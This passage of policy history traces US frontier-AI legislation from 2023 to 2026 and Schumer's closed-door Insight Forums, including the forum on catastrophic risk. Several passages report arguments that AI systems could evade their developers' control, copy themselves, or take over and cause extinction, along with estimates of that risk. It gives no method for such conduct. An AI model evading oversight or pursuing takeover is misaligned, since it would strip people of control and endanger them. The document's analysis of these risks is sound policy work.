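Romney introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, nineteen months after Altman's testimony and eight months after the framework. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024) lists as cosponsors the three other senators behind the framework and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, which had no realistic chance of acting on it before January 3, when the Congress ended and Romney retired. Still, it was the first legislation from either group, and it specified much of what the frameworks had left open.

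The bill kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, added radiological threats to the list, and covered any such model that people in the United States could use. It chose the Commerce Department as the overseer and authorized $50 million for a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office there. The office would open within 180 days, under an official whom the Senate had to confirm.

According to the copy of the bill in AGORA, by the time a company finished training a covered model, it would have had to follow federal standards for protecting the model from theft and for red-teaming, which means having people attack a model to find its flaws. Before release, the company would have to run an evaluation designed by the office, notify the office and send in the results. The office could then open a review, which it would have to finish within 90 days. If it found that the company had not done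 enough about the listed threats, it could prohibit the release.

A company that received a prohibition was entitled to an explanation and technical advice. It could fix the model and ask for another review, again within 90 days, or ask the Secretary of Commerce to overrule the office. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. Breaking the act's other rules could bring fines of up to $1 million a day.

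The bill's review process was weaker than the license in the framework. The bill kept a model off the market only if the government rejected it, whereas a license would have required approval first. The office could also choose not to review a model at all. The text did not expressly forbid a company from releasing its model during a review, although the Commerce Secretary could set timelines by regulation, which might have closed the gap. The bill also dropped the tiered licenses and the duty to notify the government before training.

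Like the framework, the bill also covered hardware. It would have required sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing to identify their foreign customers, and owners of data centers with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second to report the centers' locations. At full capacity, a center at that threshold would take a million seconds, or just under twelve days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs fall well short of full capacity, so a month or more is realistic. The reports would have given officials a list of the places where someone could train a covered model fairly quickly.

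### Arguments over the design

Licensing requires a company to produce evidence about a model's safety before it can earn anything from the model. Without that requirement, officials who suspect that a model is dangerous have to find the evidence themselves, and most of it is inside the company. Licensing can also help a cautious company. If OpenAI voluntarily spends three months fixing a problem, a rival can use those months to take its customers, but a rule that binds both companies removes much of that disadvantage.

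Both advantages depend on having a good test, and in 2023 there was no agreed one. Amodei raised this objection when he warned of a rubber stamp. The Romney group responded, in effect, by giving the government a year to write the test. Their bill did specify that the test should measure how much a model increased the danger compared with what a person could do without any covered model. For example, if someone could work out six of the ten steps to a weapon with a search engine and smaller AI models, and seven with the new model, the test would measure that one extra step.

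That is the right thing to measure, but it is hard to measure safely because the obvious experiment is to ask people to attempt dangerous work. The bill also set no limit on how large an increase was acceptable, leaving that to the office's scoring rules, and it had the developer evaluate its own model. A deadline can make an agency publish a test without ensuring that the test is good. The stronger defense of the bill is that the office would have learned by doing while models were still fairly weak.

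Altman and Marcus had both warned the Senate that costly rules could protect big companies from small ones. The sponsors answered that their rules would apply only to what Sen. Jack Reed's office called the very largest and most advanced models. The bill also declared that new requirements should not bar new entrants. That declaration had no legal force, but the threshold was a good answer, because a company that can afford 10²⁶ operations can also afford an evaluation. Still, a 90-day delay would hurt a young company with one product more than it would hurt Google.

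The bill also weakened its sponsors' answer by treating anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (gave it some extra training) as the model's developer. A startup that adapted somebody else's large published model and sold the result would apparently have had the same duties as OpenAI. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework was more open to this objection because its high-risk category had no minimum size.

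Open models were a harder problem. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, researchers can examine it and small firms can build on it without paying a large company. Critics fear that licensing would end open release for the most capable models. Under the Romney framework, low-risk models could still get a license for it. But if a model is able to help with a biological weapon and has been trained to refuse, anyone who downloads it can train the refusals away. A regulator who asks whether the safeguards are sufficient would therefore have to turn down open release for every model of this kind. Bengio, who wanted governments to stop companies from publishing such models, would see that as the purpose of the rule.

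The December bill made this conflict worse by dropping the tiers, so the office could only permit or prohibit. It also covered foreign developers whose models Americans could use. That was fair to American companies but hard to enforce, because a fine would do little to deter a company abroad that had already put its model online.

A fixed threshold would miss more of the dangerous models over time, because better training methods let developers reach a given level of danger with less computing. A week after Romney introduced his bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek published V3, a model that did better than the original GPT-4 on most standard tests. DeepSeek reported that V3 used 37 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, for each piece of text, and that it learned from 14.8 trillion such pieces. The usual rule of thumb for estimating training computation is to multiply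 the two figures together and then by six, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a thirtieth of the threshold and roughly a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4.

The sponsors had anticipated this problem. Their framework called for regular reassessment of the number, and the bill required the Secretary of Commerce to recommend changes to Congress at least every two years, based on what models could do. But the bill gave the Secretary no clear power to make the changes, so Congress would probably have had to pass another law each time. This was a weak safeguard, given how long the first bill text took to produce. It would have been better to let the agency adjust the number itself, within limits.

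The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the danger of losing control of advanced AI, published its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* in 2024. MIRI praised the framework as one of the first legislative efforts on extreme risks but said that it dealt only with misuse. It argued that an autonomous system people can't control could cause a catastrophe even when its users mean well. The sponsors did not take the advice. Their bill barred the office from requiring tests for anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and other dangers would get a study every two years. A test for cyber abilities might have caught some of what MIRI worried about, but the bill had no test for whether a model would evade its developer's control, one of the first examples Altman had given in May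 2023.

### The bills of 2025 and 2026

Political opinion turned against licensing after 2023. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington policy institute, describes a federal government that had come to worry about overregulation and opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. It also finds an emerging consensus on a milder requirement that developers write, follow and publish safety plans.

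In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a testing program in the Energy Department. Developers whose systems crossed a computing threshold would have to take part before putting their models on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This focus on testing the most powerful systems was much closer to Romney's approach than to the two senators' own 2023 framework, which proposed a license covering many kinds of harm.

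Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the next major bill, the FRONTIER Act, in the House in July 2026 with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but placed more duties on larger companies. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every developer above the threshold would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. Those with at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years and more than $50 million in revenue would also have to publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit. Those with $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would have to keep an outside verifier permanently.

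The FRONTIER Act licensed verifiers but did not require advance approval for models. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk had 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model by emergency order. A provisional order lasted 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal required a new finding. If the company demanded a hearing, the Secretary had to justify the order. This was the reverse of licensing, because the company could sell a model until the government showed that it was dangerous.

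The FRONTIER Act went beyond the proposals of 2023 and 2024 in other ways. It covered models that evade their developers' control, which answered MIRI's complaint. It also let the Secretary restrict a model that a company was using only internally, whereas Romney's bill let the government prohibit only release outside the company. Officials could raise the threshold without going back to Congress, which would free older, weaker models from the rules as the frontier advanced, but they could not lower it to cover a small model that turned out to be dangerous.

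The original version would also have barred states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in several areas, including audits and incident reports. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that negotiators on a Senate draft that September also wanted to override state AI laws, along with a legal duty of care for AI companies and power to block unsafe models. By December, Trahan's revised bill had dropped the override, and Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor. Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three main frontier AI bills then proposed would override stronger state laws.

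One of the three, the MONITOR Act, revived licensing in full. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it in the Senate on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Independent organizations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues remark that requiring approval would in effect turn the Trump administration's existing practice into law. If they are right, the idea that the government should decide when a company may release software, which was the strangest part of licensing in 2023, had become fairly normal before Congress voted on it.

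Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026, and a discussion draft on December 2. Jacobs defended the proposal by saying that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the bill, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

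The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside NIST, require companies to set and keep limits on how fast their models' abilities grow. Hashim and colleagues point out that the center could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 framework included a similar power. The nearest precedent was the open letter calling for a six-month pause, which the senators and most of the witnesses had treated as unrealistic. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months.

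| Proposal | Form | Models covered | Who would judge them | Main power over a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley | Framework, September 2023 | "Sophisticated" general models; high-risk uses | New independent body | Refuse a license |
| Romney group | Framework, April 2024 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Four options | Refuse or limit a license |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Bill, December 2024 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Commerce Department | Prohibit release after a review |
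| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Bill, September 2025 | Above a computing threshold | Energy Department | Require testing before release |
| FRONTIER Act, original version | Bill, July 2026 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Private verifiers with a federal license | Suspend by emergency order |
| MONITOR Act | Bill, December 2026 | Advanced models | Independent organizations | Refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, December 2026 | Frontier models | Government evaluators | Block release; limit growth in abilities |

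The three proposals of late 2026 keep the central demand of 2023, that someone outside the company examine the most powerful models and that the government be able to stop one. They would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, as Romney's bill would have, rather than create the separate AI agency that Altman, Marcus and Smith wanted. The MONITOR Act also repeats the late timing of earlier proposals. Schiff introduced it a month before the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so he will almost certainly have to introduce it again.

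## The closed-door Insight Forums of autumn 2023

Schumer held nine closed-door AI Insight Forums for senators between September and December 2023. The first took place the day after Microsoft's Smith testified in public, and its 22 guests included the heads of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. Schumer hoped that senators would learn enough about AI, and agree on enough, to pass a broad law within months. One forum was about catastrophic risk.

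### Schumer's framework and his case for a new process

Schumer announced the forums on June 21, 2023, in a speech at CSIS, along with his SAFE Innovation Framework. SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations and explainability. Security covered workers' jobs as well as national defense, accountability covered problems such as bias and copyright, and foundations covered elections and democratic values. Explainability meant that users should be able to find out why an AI system gave a particular answer. The framework set goals but no rules for reaching them, so it was much further from being a law than the one Blumenthal and Hawley published that September.

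Schumer put innovation ahead of all four goals. In the prepared text of his speech, Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, he called innovation "our north star" and argued that without guardrails, public distrust could slow or even halt AI. On this view, safety is mainly a way to keep innovation going. That is a decent argument for rules on biased hiring software, which people encounter and complain about. It is a poor argument for rules on catastrophic risk, because a disaster that hasn't happened yet may not reduce public trust in AI much, and rules written after it happens would come too late.

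The speech listed "the risk of being unable to manage this technology altogether" among the dangers. The one-page summary that Senate Democrats published omits that risk and lists job losses, misuse by adversaries and other bad actors, disinformation and bias as the pressing concerns.

Schumer wanted a new process because he thought AI moved too fast, and Congress had too little experience with it, for hearings to be enough. He doubted that senators taking turns asking questions for five minutes each, on different issues, would arrive at good policy before the technology changed again. He wanted experts who disagreed to argue around one table, "doing years of work in a matter of months." The committees would still write the bills. Asked for a timeline, he said it would take months, not weeks or years, according to the CSIS transcript (2023).

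His second reason was probably that no single committee could do the job. In the speech he named five committee chairs whose help he needed. Running the effort through one chair's committee would have annoyed the other four, while a forum open to all 100 senators belonged to no committee.

### How the forums ran and who came

Schumer hosted the forums with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. At the first forum, each guest spoke for three minutes on a subject of their choice, and Schumer and Rounds then led a discussion (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023). Other senators could attend but could not make remarks or question the guests (Axios, 2023). Schumer had said in July that he wanted senators and their staff to "just listen," VentureBeat reported. The hosts did not admit the press or the public, but they asked guests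 for written statements, with a limit of five pages at the eighth forum, and Schumer's office posted these online.

The most complete record of the series is *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), which lists the guests at all nine forums and the senators at most of them.

| Forum | Date | Subject | Guests | Senators besides the four hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 13 | Opening discussion | 22 | Over 60 in all |
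| 2 | October 24 | Innovation | 21 | At least 3 |
| 3 | November 1 | Workforce | 15 | No list |
| 4 | November 1 | High-impact uses, such as finance and health | 16 | No list |
| 5 | November 8 | Democracy and elections | 18 | 11 across forums 5 and 6 |
| 6 | November 8 | Privacy and liability | 16 | 11 across forums 5 and 6 |
| 7 | November 29 | Transparency, explainability and copyright | 19 | 5 |
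| 8 | December 6 | Risk, alignment and doomsday scenarios | 17 | 2 |
| 9 | December 6 | National security | 21 | 5 |

The forums had 165 places in total, a few of which went to people who came twice. Miller sorted the 108 guests of the first six forums by sector and counted 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. The civil society category is loose and includes both the conservative Heritage Foundation and a union of shop workers. Industry supplied about two-fifths of these guests, less than the forums' reputation would suggest.

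The mix of guests varied widely between forums. Five of the 15 guests at the workforce forum led or represented unions. At the first forum, about 60 percent of guests were well-known figures from technology companies. The ninth had 21 guests, mostly from the technology and defense industries, with only two civil society groups and one union represented. Most senators who attended any forum attended the first, so they heard from a more industry-heavy group than the series as a whole.

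The format did not give experts much time either. Schumer had complained about five-minute questions, but at the eighth forum 17 people shared two hours, or about seven minutes each. The three witnesses at each of Blumenthal's hearings had far longer to explain their views. Guests at the fourth forum told Miller they had felt rushed. One of them, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, answered "EVERYTHING" when asked what else she would have liked to discuss.

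### September 13: every guest raised a hand

In the best-known moment of the series, Schumer asked the guests at the first forum whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and all of them raised their hands. He told reporters about the show of hands in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks* and took it as a message that Congress had to try to act.

The question left open what role government should have. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, attended and planned to say, "We should not create a licensing regime for AI," because licenses would favor large, established companies, according to a preview IBM gave reporters, quoted in Michigan Public's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators* (2023). Altman, who had asked the Senate for licenses in May, also attended. Jensen Huang of Nvidia came to argue that Congress should check existing laws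 before passing new ones. All three could honestly raise a hand, because a ban on faked campaign videos and a bigger budget for NIST would both count as a role for government.

If Schumer had asked whether the government should be able to block the release of a dangerous model, the attendees would have disagreed, and he would have learned more about their positions. Jalonick and O'Brien concluded that the executives had only "loosely endorsed" regulation. An unnamed attendee described the most specific agreement, telling Fortune (2023) that there seemed to be broad support for some kind of independent assessment of AI systems. A show of hands on that would also have been useful.

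Summarizing the day, Schumer said government should pay for "transformational" innovation, such as work on curing cancer. One guest had put the cost at $32 billion, a figure that reappeared in the senators' roadmap the next year. Schumer said government should also support "sustainable" innovation, meaning guardrails against bias, job losses and even the doomsday scenarios that Musk and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had raised. He said guardrails might need even more government effort than transformational innovation, because some companies would ignore voluntary promises and drag the rest down. This was a good argument for binding rules, but he did not say what the rules should be.

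At the second forum, Schumer reminded the guests of the earlier show of hands. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought it meant they could go straight to discussing what kind of regulation to adopt and how. But the guests visibly disagreed about how much regulation was reasonable. They included Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who had published a manifesto against slowing AI the week before. Industry guests concentrated on federal money for research, and more government spending was the easiest thing for such a group to agree on.

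### December 6: the forum on doomsday scenarios

The eighth forum was the only one devoted to catastrophic risk. Seven of its 17 guests came from companies or investment firms: Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic; Aleksander Mądry, head of preparedness at OpenAI; Andrew Ng of AI Fund; Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; Robert Playter of the robot maker Boston Dynamics; Vijay Balasubramaniyan of the voice-security company Pindrop; and Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that works on biosecurity. Four came from universities: Bengio, Russell, Renée Cummings and Alexander Titus. The other six were Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI; Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank; Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society; Huey-Meei Chang of CSET; Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO's technology institute; and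 Okezue Bell of Fidutam, a group that campaigns for responsible technology.

The first hour covered risks and the second covered solutions. In his opening statement, Schumer said the aim was to consider "what guardrails, if any," should prevent long-term harm. He also asked the guests to stop comparing AI to fire, electricity, nuclear power or bioweapons. Ng had already compared it to electricity in his written statement.

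Schumer then gave everyone thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)." AI researchers use "p(doom)" as slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster for humanity, and "p(hope)" is its hopeful counterpart. One guest called it "kind of surreal" to hear this in the Senate. The answers varied widely and some people declined to give one, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*. Schumer would not give his own number.

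Bourgon put the risk of doom in the double digits. He told Miller that he didn't care much whether it was a coin flip, two heads in a row or Russian roulette (50, 25 or about 17 percent), because all were unacceptable. Omaar gave no number but put the risk in the same range as other unproven dangers, such as a particle accelerator creating a black hole. Russell rejected the question because, he said, people were deciding what would happen and not just predicting it as they would the weather.

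Several guests answered zero. Russell told Miller that these guests coincided "almost perfectly with the people who have a financial interest in the matter," and that he was a little surprised the senators had invited them to a discussion of extreme risk.

His remark is worth taking seriously, but it proves less than it seems to. There is no public record of who said what, so nobody can check it. People who think the risk is zero are also more likely to invest in AI, so the belief may have come before the investment. Nor did all the companies dismiss the risk, since the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the statement on extinction that May. Still, it would take an extraordinary argument to show that a new technology has no chance of causing a disaster, even if there are good reasons to think one unlikely. Russell said that nobody in the room claimed to know how to control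 such systems, while many said there was no risk.

The question was also a poor way to find out what the guests thought. It gave no time period, and thirty seconds was too little time to define doom. One guest might mean extinction within ten years and another a serious setback at some point in the future, so their numbers could not be compared. But all of them had to respond to the possibility, which they could have avoided if asked about "long-term risks".

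Guests argued most about whether AGI should be the main worry. Bell said many thought dealing with discrimination and disinformation now would help prevent larger disasters later. Some asked whether the alarm about AGI was a trick by companies such as OpenAI to get rules that would keep out competitors, but attendees told Miller that the group quickly dismissed the idea.

### Four written arguments

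Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, made the most alarming case. He thought that developers might build AI that matched people at most mental tasks within a decade, and possibly within a few years. He expected AI to then far surpass people, as machines usually do once they match them at a task such as chess. To stay in control of such a system, people would have to give it goals that matched their own, which researchers call alignment. But developers train these systems more than they design them, and can't interpret the trillions of numbers inside them. Bourgon concluded that if smarter-than-human AI arrived before anyone solved alignment, the most likely result was human extinction.

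The last step of the argument is the weakest, because our failure to understand a system does not imply that it will have goals that conflict with ours, or that it will win. Bourgon supported this step by pointing out that humans have wiped out many other species without hating them, just by pursuing other goals. That shows how it could happen, but not that it is the most likely outcome. Most of what he recommended would still make sense, though, if the chance were only one in ten.

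His proposals went much further than any senator's. He asked for a new office that could license frontier AI development. Until it existed, companies could test their models for dangerous abilities and report the results to the new US AI Safety Institute, which Congress could empower to stop development in an emergency. He also wanted a registry of advanced chips, recording each one's location, owner and purpose. In the longer run, he wanted the United States to lead a coalition of countries that agreed not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. The coalition would keep the most powerful chips in a limited number of monitored data centers, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

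Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, argued mainly that developers should have to prove to regulators that a system is safe before releasing it, as the makers of airliners and medicines do. He admitted that "safe" was too vague to test and suggested that Congress start with a few "red lines" that would prohibit systems from copying themselves, breaking into other computers, revealing national security secrets, or defaming real people. He repeated his July proposal that developers be required to withdraw any system that crossed a red line.

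The lines vary widely in importance. In 2023 chatbots regularly made up damaging stories about real people, so a strict ban on defamation would probably have taken most of them off the market. Russell would have accepted that, because he wanted to put companies under that kind of pressure. The proposal was weakest on open models. Russell wanted every copy to contain code that let a regulator switch it off, but he had pointed out earlier that it was "trivially easy" to remove safeguards from such models. Users could presumably remove the off switch too, unless the chips enforced it, and he did mention a proposal for controls in hardware.

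Ng (2023) made the best-developed case on the other side in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. He thought Congress should regulate applications and leave the underlying technology alone. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a car or a machine in a bioweapons lab. The law regulates cars and weapons without limiting the horsepower of motors. He thought judging an AI model by the computing power used to train it, as Biden's executive order did, was as mistaken as limiting a motor's horsepower. He wanted rules to get stricter as a product reached more people, much as Marcus had suggested in May.

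The comparison with a motor holds for a lot of AI, but it assumes the point in dispute, because a motor does nothing until somebody builds it into a machine and switches it on. Bourgon feared a system that makes plans and acts on them, possibly before its developer has sold it to anyone. If such systems are possible, the danger comes from the technology itself, and a law on applications would apply too late.

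Ng then explained how he reached his estimate, which Schumer's thirty-second question had not allowed. He reasoned that three things would have to happen for AI to take over and cause extinction within 100 years. A leading system would have to adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity, which he put at less than 1 in 1,000. Other leading systems would have to fail to notice or stop it, which he put at less than 1 in 100. The system would also have to gain the means to kill everyone, again at less than 1 in 100. Multiplying the three figures gives 1 in 10 million.

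He called this an illustration, and setting out the steps makes it easier to see where people disagree. The result depends almost entirely on the inputs. Someone who gave each step a 10 percent chance would get 1 in 1,000, which is ten thousand times higher. The steps may also be connected. If companies train their systems in similar ways, whatever makes one go wrong may affect the others, which would then be poor safeguards against it. Ng defended his first estimate partly by noting that today's models already know that people want them to obey the law. But a system can know what people want and still do something else, which was what worried Bourgon and Russell.

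On biological weapons, Ng was more open to evidence. He wrote that chatbots can give good advice on winning an Olympic medal, but winning one is still very hard. He expected a warning before terrorists could benefit, because drug companies, which have far more resources, would first start producing large numbers of cheap cures. But by mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had tightened their safeguards on biology, and drug companies had not yet begun producing cheap cures in large numbers.

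In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar objected to the way people talked about AI, especially the phrase "God-like AI." Omaar compared such talk to some people's fear, before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider, that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It didn't, and stopping the research would have been a mistake. But physicists could point to cosmic rays, which had been hitting the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without harm, and nobody has a similar reassurance about AI.

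But Omaar still wanted senators to prepare for the risk. She wrote that experts disagreed and lawmakers couldn't know who was right. She proposed an institute, modeled on the search for extraterrestrial life, that would define AGI, develop tests for it, and prepare a plan in case somebody built it. Companies would take part voluntarily. The proposal was cheap and sensible, but if Bourgon was right, detecting AGI after a company had built it might be too late.

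The four agreed on more than their tone suggests. Bourgon and Ng, whose views were among the furthest apart, both wanted more money for NIST to study dangerous AI. Ng also wanted Congress to force the largest platforms to share information with researchers and journalists. Like the witnesses at the Judiciary hearings, they disagreed about whether the government should be able to stop a developer.

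### Schumer's conclusions and the empty seats

Schumer ended with four points on which he thought everyone could agree (Schumer 2023, *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*). First, AI can do great good or great harm. Second, competition among developers of open models could improve safety, but only if the leading companies became more open. Third, Congress must create and enforce guardrails to stop unscrupulous companies from starting a race to the bottom, on long-term risks as well as on bias and disinformation. Fourth, alignment research is key to reducing existential risk, and the federal government should help it happen quickly and in the United States.

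The third point went further than his opening statement, in which he had said "if any." The second can hardly have been unanimous, because Russell had written that open models dramatically increased every risk on his list, and Bengio had asked the Senate in July to stop companies from releasing more of them. None of the four points mentioned licenses, mandatory tests or a new agency. The most concrete was about research, which the government could support without restricting anyone. Schumer also told reporters that some guests he had expected to be very worried about catastrophe were less so.

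Few senators heard any of this in person. Besides the hosts, Miller lists only Democrats Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California as attending. More than 60 senators had come to the first forum, and five besides the hosts came to the one on national security later the same day.

The attendance numbers don't show that senators were indifferent to catastrophic risk. Attendance had collapsed long before December, and a forum with Musk and Zuckerberg was bound to draw a bigger crowd than one with Russell and Bourgon. The difference between two senators and five is too small to mean much, and the list counts people who came for only part of a session. The room was more crowded than usual because many congressional staff came, and staff do most of the work of writing bills.

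None of the six senators behind the two licensing frameworks appears on the list, which is a better reason for doubt. Blumenthal and Hawley had already heard Russell and Bengio in July. Romney, Reed, Moran and King published their framework on extreme risks only four months after the forum they apparently missed. The count does show that the forum could not have done what Schumer wanted for the Senate as a whole. At least nine in ten senators were not there when the experts argued about catastrophe, so any agreement in the room was among guests, hosts and staff.

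### Secrecy and the influence of industry

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on Schumer's leadership team, was the sharpest critic of the format. She said that technology billionaires who wanted to lobby Congress for rules protecting their near-monopolies could do it in public (Washington Examiner, *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*, 2023). She pointed out that the Senate could already question such people at hearings, sometimes under oath. After the first forum, she complained that senators had to sit there and "ask no questions" (Axios, 2023). Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, found the session helpful but didn't understand why it was closed either.

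Hawley skipped the forum, which he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech." Graham, who also skipped it, told Communications Daily (2023) that it was like trying to solve alcohol problems by meeting with beer distributors. Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, was not surprised that big companies favored regulation, since only they could afford to deal with regulators. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, estimated the attendees' combined wealth at $550 billion and doubted that they could represent the public.

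Schumer defended the forums by saying that the subject was so technical that senators needed experts, and he compared the process to the one behind the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which paid for American chip factories (Confino, 2023, *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*). Rounds said that the guests competed with one another and held different views. Young challenged the critics to name anyone missing from the list. Other senators, including Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, saw nothing wrong with the format. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who studies biased algorithms, attended the first forum and said that the organizers had taken a lot of care over balance.

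The comparison with the CHIPS Act is weaker than it looks because that law gave companies money, so the experts who knew most about chips had every reason to help it pass. A licensing law would instead restrict the companies whose leaders attended the forums.

Schumer also said that guests had talked to one another "unvarnished," and candor is the best argument for meeting in private. Privacy probably added little candor at the first forum, where executives gave short prepared speeches and some of their companies passed the text to reporters. It may have mattered more at the eighth, where people had to answer an awkward question at once, but secrecy also did more harm there. Blumenthal could hold Altman to his public words about superhuman intelligence, but nobody can do the same with whatever Mądry of OpenAI or Kaplan of Anthropic told Schumer about the probability of doom. Publishing the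 written statements helped, though *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Schumer's office, lists only 15 of the 17 guests and can't show how anyone responded to a challenge. After the first forum Schumer said that later ones might be open to the public, but all nine were private.

### Back to the committees

When the last forum ended, the hosts handed the work to the committees. "Now it's time for the committees to actually step in," Rounds told reporters. He said the group had "five or six" bills in mind but would not name them, because committees would be less willing to take up ideas that somebody else had already claimed. Schumer said work on legislation had begun but that he didn't expect laws in every area. He had already named AI in elections as one of his highest priorities.

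The hosts had introduced one bill of their own in October, the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act. It would set up a program to reward people who find flaws in AI systems, and it would require reports on subjects such as AI in finance and the military. It did not address the release of dangerous models.

Rounds's tact made sense, since the hosts could not report a bill from committees they did not run. It also meant that after three months of meetings, the committee chairs received no draft text, list of priorities or deadline. The four hosts spent the winter and spring writing up what they had heard and published it as a roadmap in May 2024.

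## The Senate roadmap of May 2024

On May 15, 2024, five months after the last forum, Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called the Senate roadmap. The recommendations fill 16 of its 31 pages, and most of the rest is an appendix that lists the forums' guests and summarizes each session.

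The roadmap was further from becoming law than either of the licensing frameworks. Each framework outlined a single law, while the roadmap listed subjects on which the four senators thought the parties could agree. It had no bill text, the Senate never voted on it, and no committee had to respond. Schumer said the aim was to "supplement, not supplant" the committees' work, as Ambrose reported in *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge* (2024).

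The senators named only one Senate committee in their recommendations, the Appropriations Committee, which handles spending. They addressed most of the other recommendations to "the relevant committees" and set no deadlines. Because several committees could claim jurisdiction over an AI bill, this wording left open which should act first.

### The eight parts

The first and longest part, on innovation, mostly lists things for the government to fund. The second part, on workers, suggests laws on retraining, easier immigration for people with technical skills, and better data on how automation affects jobs.

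The third part covers uses of AI that can seriously affect people's lives, such as lending, housing and health care. The senators wanted existing consumer and civil rights laws to apply to AI, and wrote that a system too opaque to check might be unacceptable where the law requires an explanation. They also wanted committees to address AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and to work on rules for self-driving vehicles and a ban on "social scoring," in which a government uses AI to rate its citizens' behavior.

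The next two parts together fill less than a page. On elections, the senators encouraged companies to watermark AI-generated content and guard against false material before the November vote. On privacy, they supported a comprehensive federal law, about the firmest position they took on regulation. They were much less firm about liability. Hawley had argued in 2023 that lawsuits would discipline AI companies better than an agency could, but the roadmap only encourages committees to consider whether the law needs new or clearer standards.

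The sixth part covers transparency and copyright, including labels for AI content and protection against unauthorized copies of a person's voice or face. The last two cover AI risks and national security, and contain nearly everything the senators wrote about catastrophe.

### A count of the recommendations

The eight parts contain 102 recommendations, of which 85 are main bullet points and 17 are separate requests in the running text. This count excludes sub-points and sentences that only introduce a list or repeat a bullet point.

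Each recommendation appears once in the table below. Those that back a pending bill, or a program described in one, count under the heading for pending bills even if they also involve money. "Study" includes requests to review a subject, explore whether something is needed, or develop criteria for a later decision.

| What the senators asked for | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Study something | 29 | How AI affects housing |
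| Write or consider legislation | 26 | A ban on social scoring |
| Spend money | 24 | AI testing at NIST |
| Other action by government | 15 | Quicker security clearances for AI specialists |
| Support a pending bill or a program in one | 5 | The CREATE AI Act |
| Voluntary steps by companies | 3 | Testing for potential harms |
| Create a legal duty specifically for AI developers | 0 | None |
| **Total** | **102** | |

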